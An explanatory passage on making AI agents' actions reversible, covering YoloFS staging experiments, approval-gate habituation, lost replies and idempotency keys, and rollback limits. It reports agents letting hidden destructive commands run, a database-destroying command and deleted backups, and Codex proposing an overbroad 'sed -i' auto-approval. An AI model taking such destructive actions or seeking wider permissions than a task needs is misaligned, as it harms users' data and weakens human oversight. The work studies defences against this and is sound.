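Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one code formatter deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

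In some of these projects the command was a compiled program, so the agent was unlikely to learn what it did by reading it. Running the command on staged files let the agent safely find out what it did, when running it directly would have been dangerous.

In the other three projects, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One setup script overwrote the project's settings, and the agent judged the new contents "safe and expected". The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but no users took part, so we don't know whether they would have. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to notice in a project that size than in a list of 50,000 changes.

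### What the approver sees

An approval gate depends on the person approving having the right information and paying attention to it. Of the 290 reports, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. The option to stop asking can be just as unclear. When Codex had to replace one word in a file, it offered to stop asking about commands that begin with "sed -i", which can edit any file.

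The approver often knows less than the agent about the current state of the system. The agent may have read forty files, while the approver sees one line of code and the agent's reason for running it. Grigorev let his agent run "destroy" because its reason sounded logical. But the approver usually knows more about what the data is for, so a good request describes the effects in terms the approver can judge. The manager in the database example might well have approved a correct-looking deletion command, but she would have objected to losing 61,300 invoices.

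Habit weakens the gate further. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a week, of which 5 would cause harm. A user who reads each request carefully stops 90% of the harmful ones, and a user who has begun to click "yes" automatically stops 10%. If 500 requests a week are enough to form the habit, the gate stops one harmful action every two weeks. If the harness asks only about the 50 most destructive actions, and these include all 5 harmful ones, a careful user stops between four and five a week. (These figures are invented, and nobody can be sure of choosing the right 50.)

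Undo reduces the number of permission requests because the harness doesn't need permission for a change it can reverse. YoloFS bases its requests on the files a command touches instead of the command's wording, and by default it doesn't ask about changes inside the project. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user's input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was about the same (99% and 98%). Codex also averaged 0.4, by running commands in a restricted area and asking only when they failed there. In both cases a program answered the requests, allowing them whenever it could, so the test doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

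YoloFS still requires approval before the agent reads a sensitive file such as a private key, because once the agent has read the contents or sent them to someone else, restoring a snapshot can't undo that.

### When the reply goes missing

Sometimes an agent can't tell whether its action took effect. For example, a payment service may charge a card, but the connection drops and the agent receives only an error. Sah and colleagues ran each of 12 tasks in pairs, once normally and once with the reply lost after the change had gone through. The agents, which used small Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time. When the harness simply retried after an error, 53% of trials duplicated an effect, such as a charge.

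The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with its request. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it returns the earlier result without repeating the action. Three of the 12 tasks used services that recognised these keys, and agents with keys recovered every time on those tasks. Keys made no difference on the six tasks whose services had no protection against repeats. Across all 12 tasks, the recovery rate was 53% with keys and 43% without, a difference that could be due to chance given how much the tasks varied.

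Sah and colleagues also gave the agent a log of its own actions, but this barely helped (44%). The log could show that the agent had sent the request, but the agent had to query the service to find out whether it had acted on it. In a follow-up, larger commercial models also completed tasks much more reliably than they recovered from faults.

The wording of an action affects how safely an agent can repeat it. If the storage agent runs "delete folder 318" twice, the second attempt deletes nothing because the folder is already gone, but running "delete the oldest folder" twice deletes two folders.

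### What a rollback leaves behind

A snapshot restores only what it contains. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, that can save and restore its state in milliseconds. Restoring the sandbox can't reverse a change to a database outside it. Reversing that change needs the cooperation of whoever runs the database. An outbox can delay an email, but once the harness releases the email, nobody can reliably recall it. If an agent posts a password where others can read it, the company has to change the password as well as delete the post.

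A snapshot stored with the data can disappear with it, as the PocketOS backups did. Git has a similar problem because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which the agent can delete. The snapshot should be stored elsewhere, protected by a password the agent doesn't have.

Restoring a snapshot also removes everything other people have done since it was taken. Suppose a shop takes 200 orders an hour, and an agent damages its database at 9 a.m. If the staff notice at 3 p.m. and restore the 9 a.m. copy, they lose 1,200 orders. They could restore only the damaged tables, but those may no longer match the rest of the database.

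A rollback also has to account for the agent's own record of its actions. If the harness restores the files but not the history, the history still contains "deleted folder 318", which is no longer true. If it rewinds the history as well, the agent has no record that the attempt failed and may repeat it. The harness can avoid both errors by adding a short note about what the agent tried and what the rollback reversed.

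Text from an abandoned attempt may still influence a model after the text is removed, because some servers keep the internal data that the model computed from it. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of openly available models in which this leftover data changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases. Recomputing the data fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open across the rollback.

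### Reversibility can be a hidden fact

An agent needs to know whether it can undo an action before it can choose the right precautions, but it may never have observed this. Railway, for example, delayed some deletions and carried out others immediately, and the PocketOS agent could not have learned from the volume itself which applied.

Wrongly believing that an action can be undone is dangerous because it makes weak evidence seem sufficient. Suppose the storage agent gains 10 points (G) by deleting a spare folder and loses 2 (L) if it deletes a live one and has to restore it from the recycle bin. By the formula L / (L + G), it needs only 17% confidence that the folder is spare. If the bin does not hold the folder and the lost data is worth 1,000 points, the agent should have been 99% confident before deleting it.

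The harness could treat every action as irreversible until someone shows that it can be undone. This is safer than wrongly assuming an action is reversible, but it sends more requests to an approver who may already be clicking "yes" out of habit. Often the agent can test the undo instead, by creating a test folder, deleting it, restoring it from the bin and comparing the contents. The folder would have to be a realistic size, since a bin that accepts a few kilobytes may not accept 50 gigabytes.
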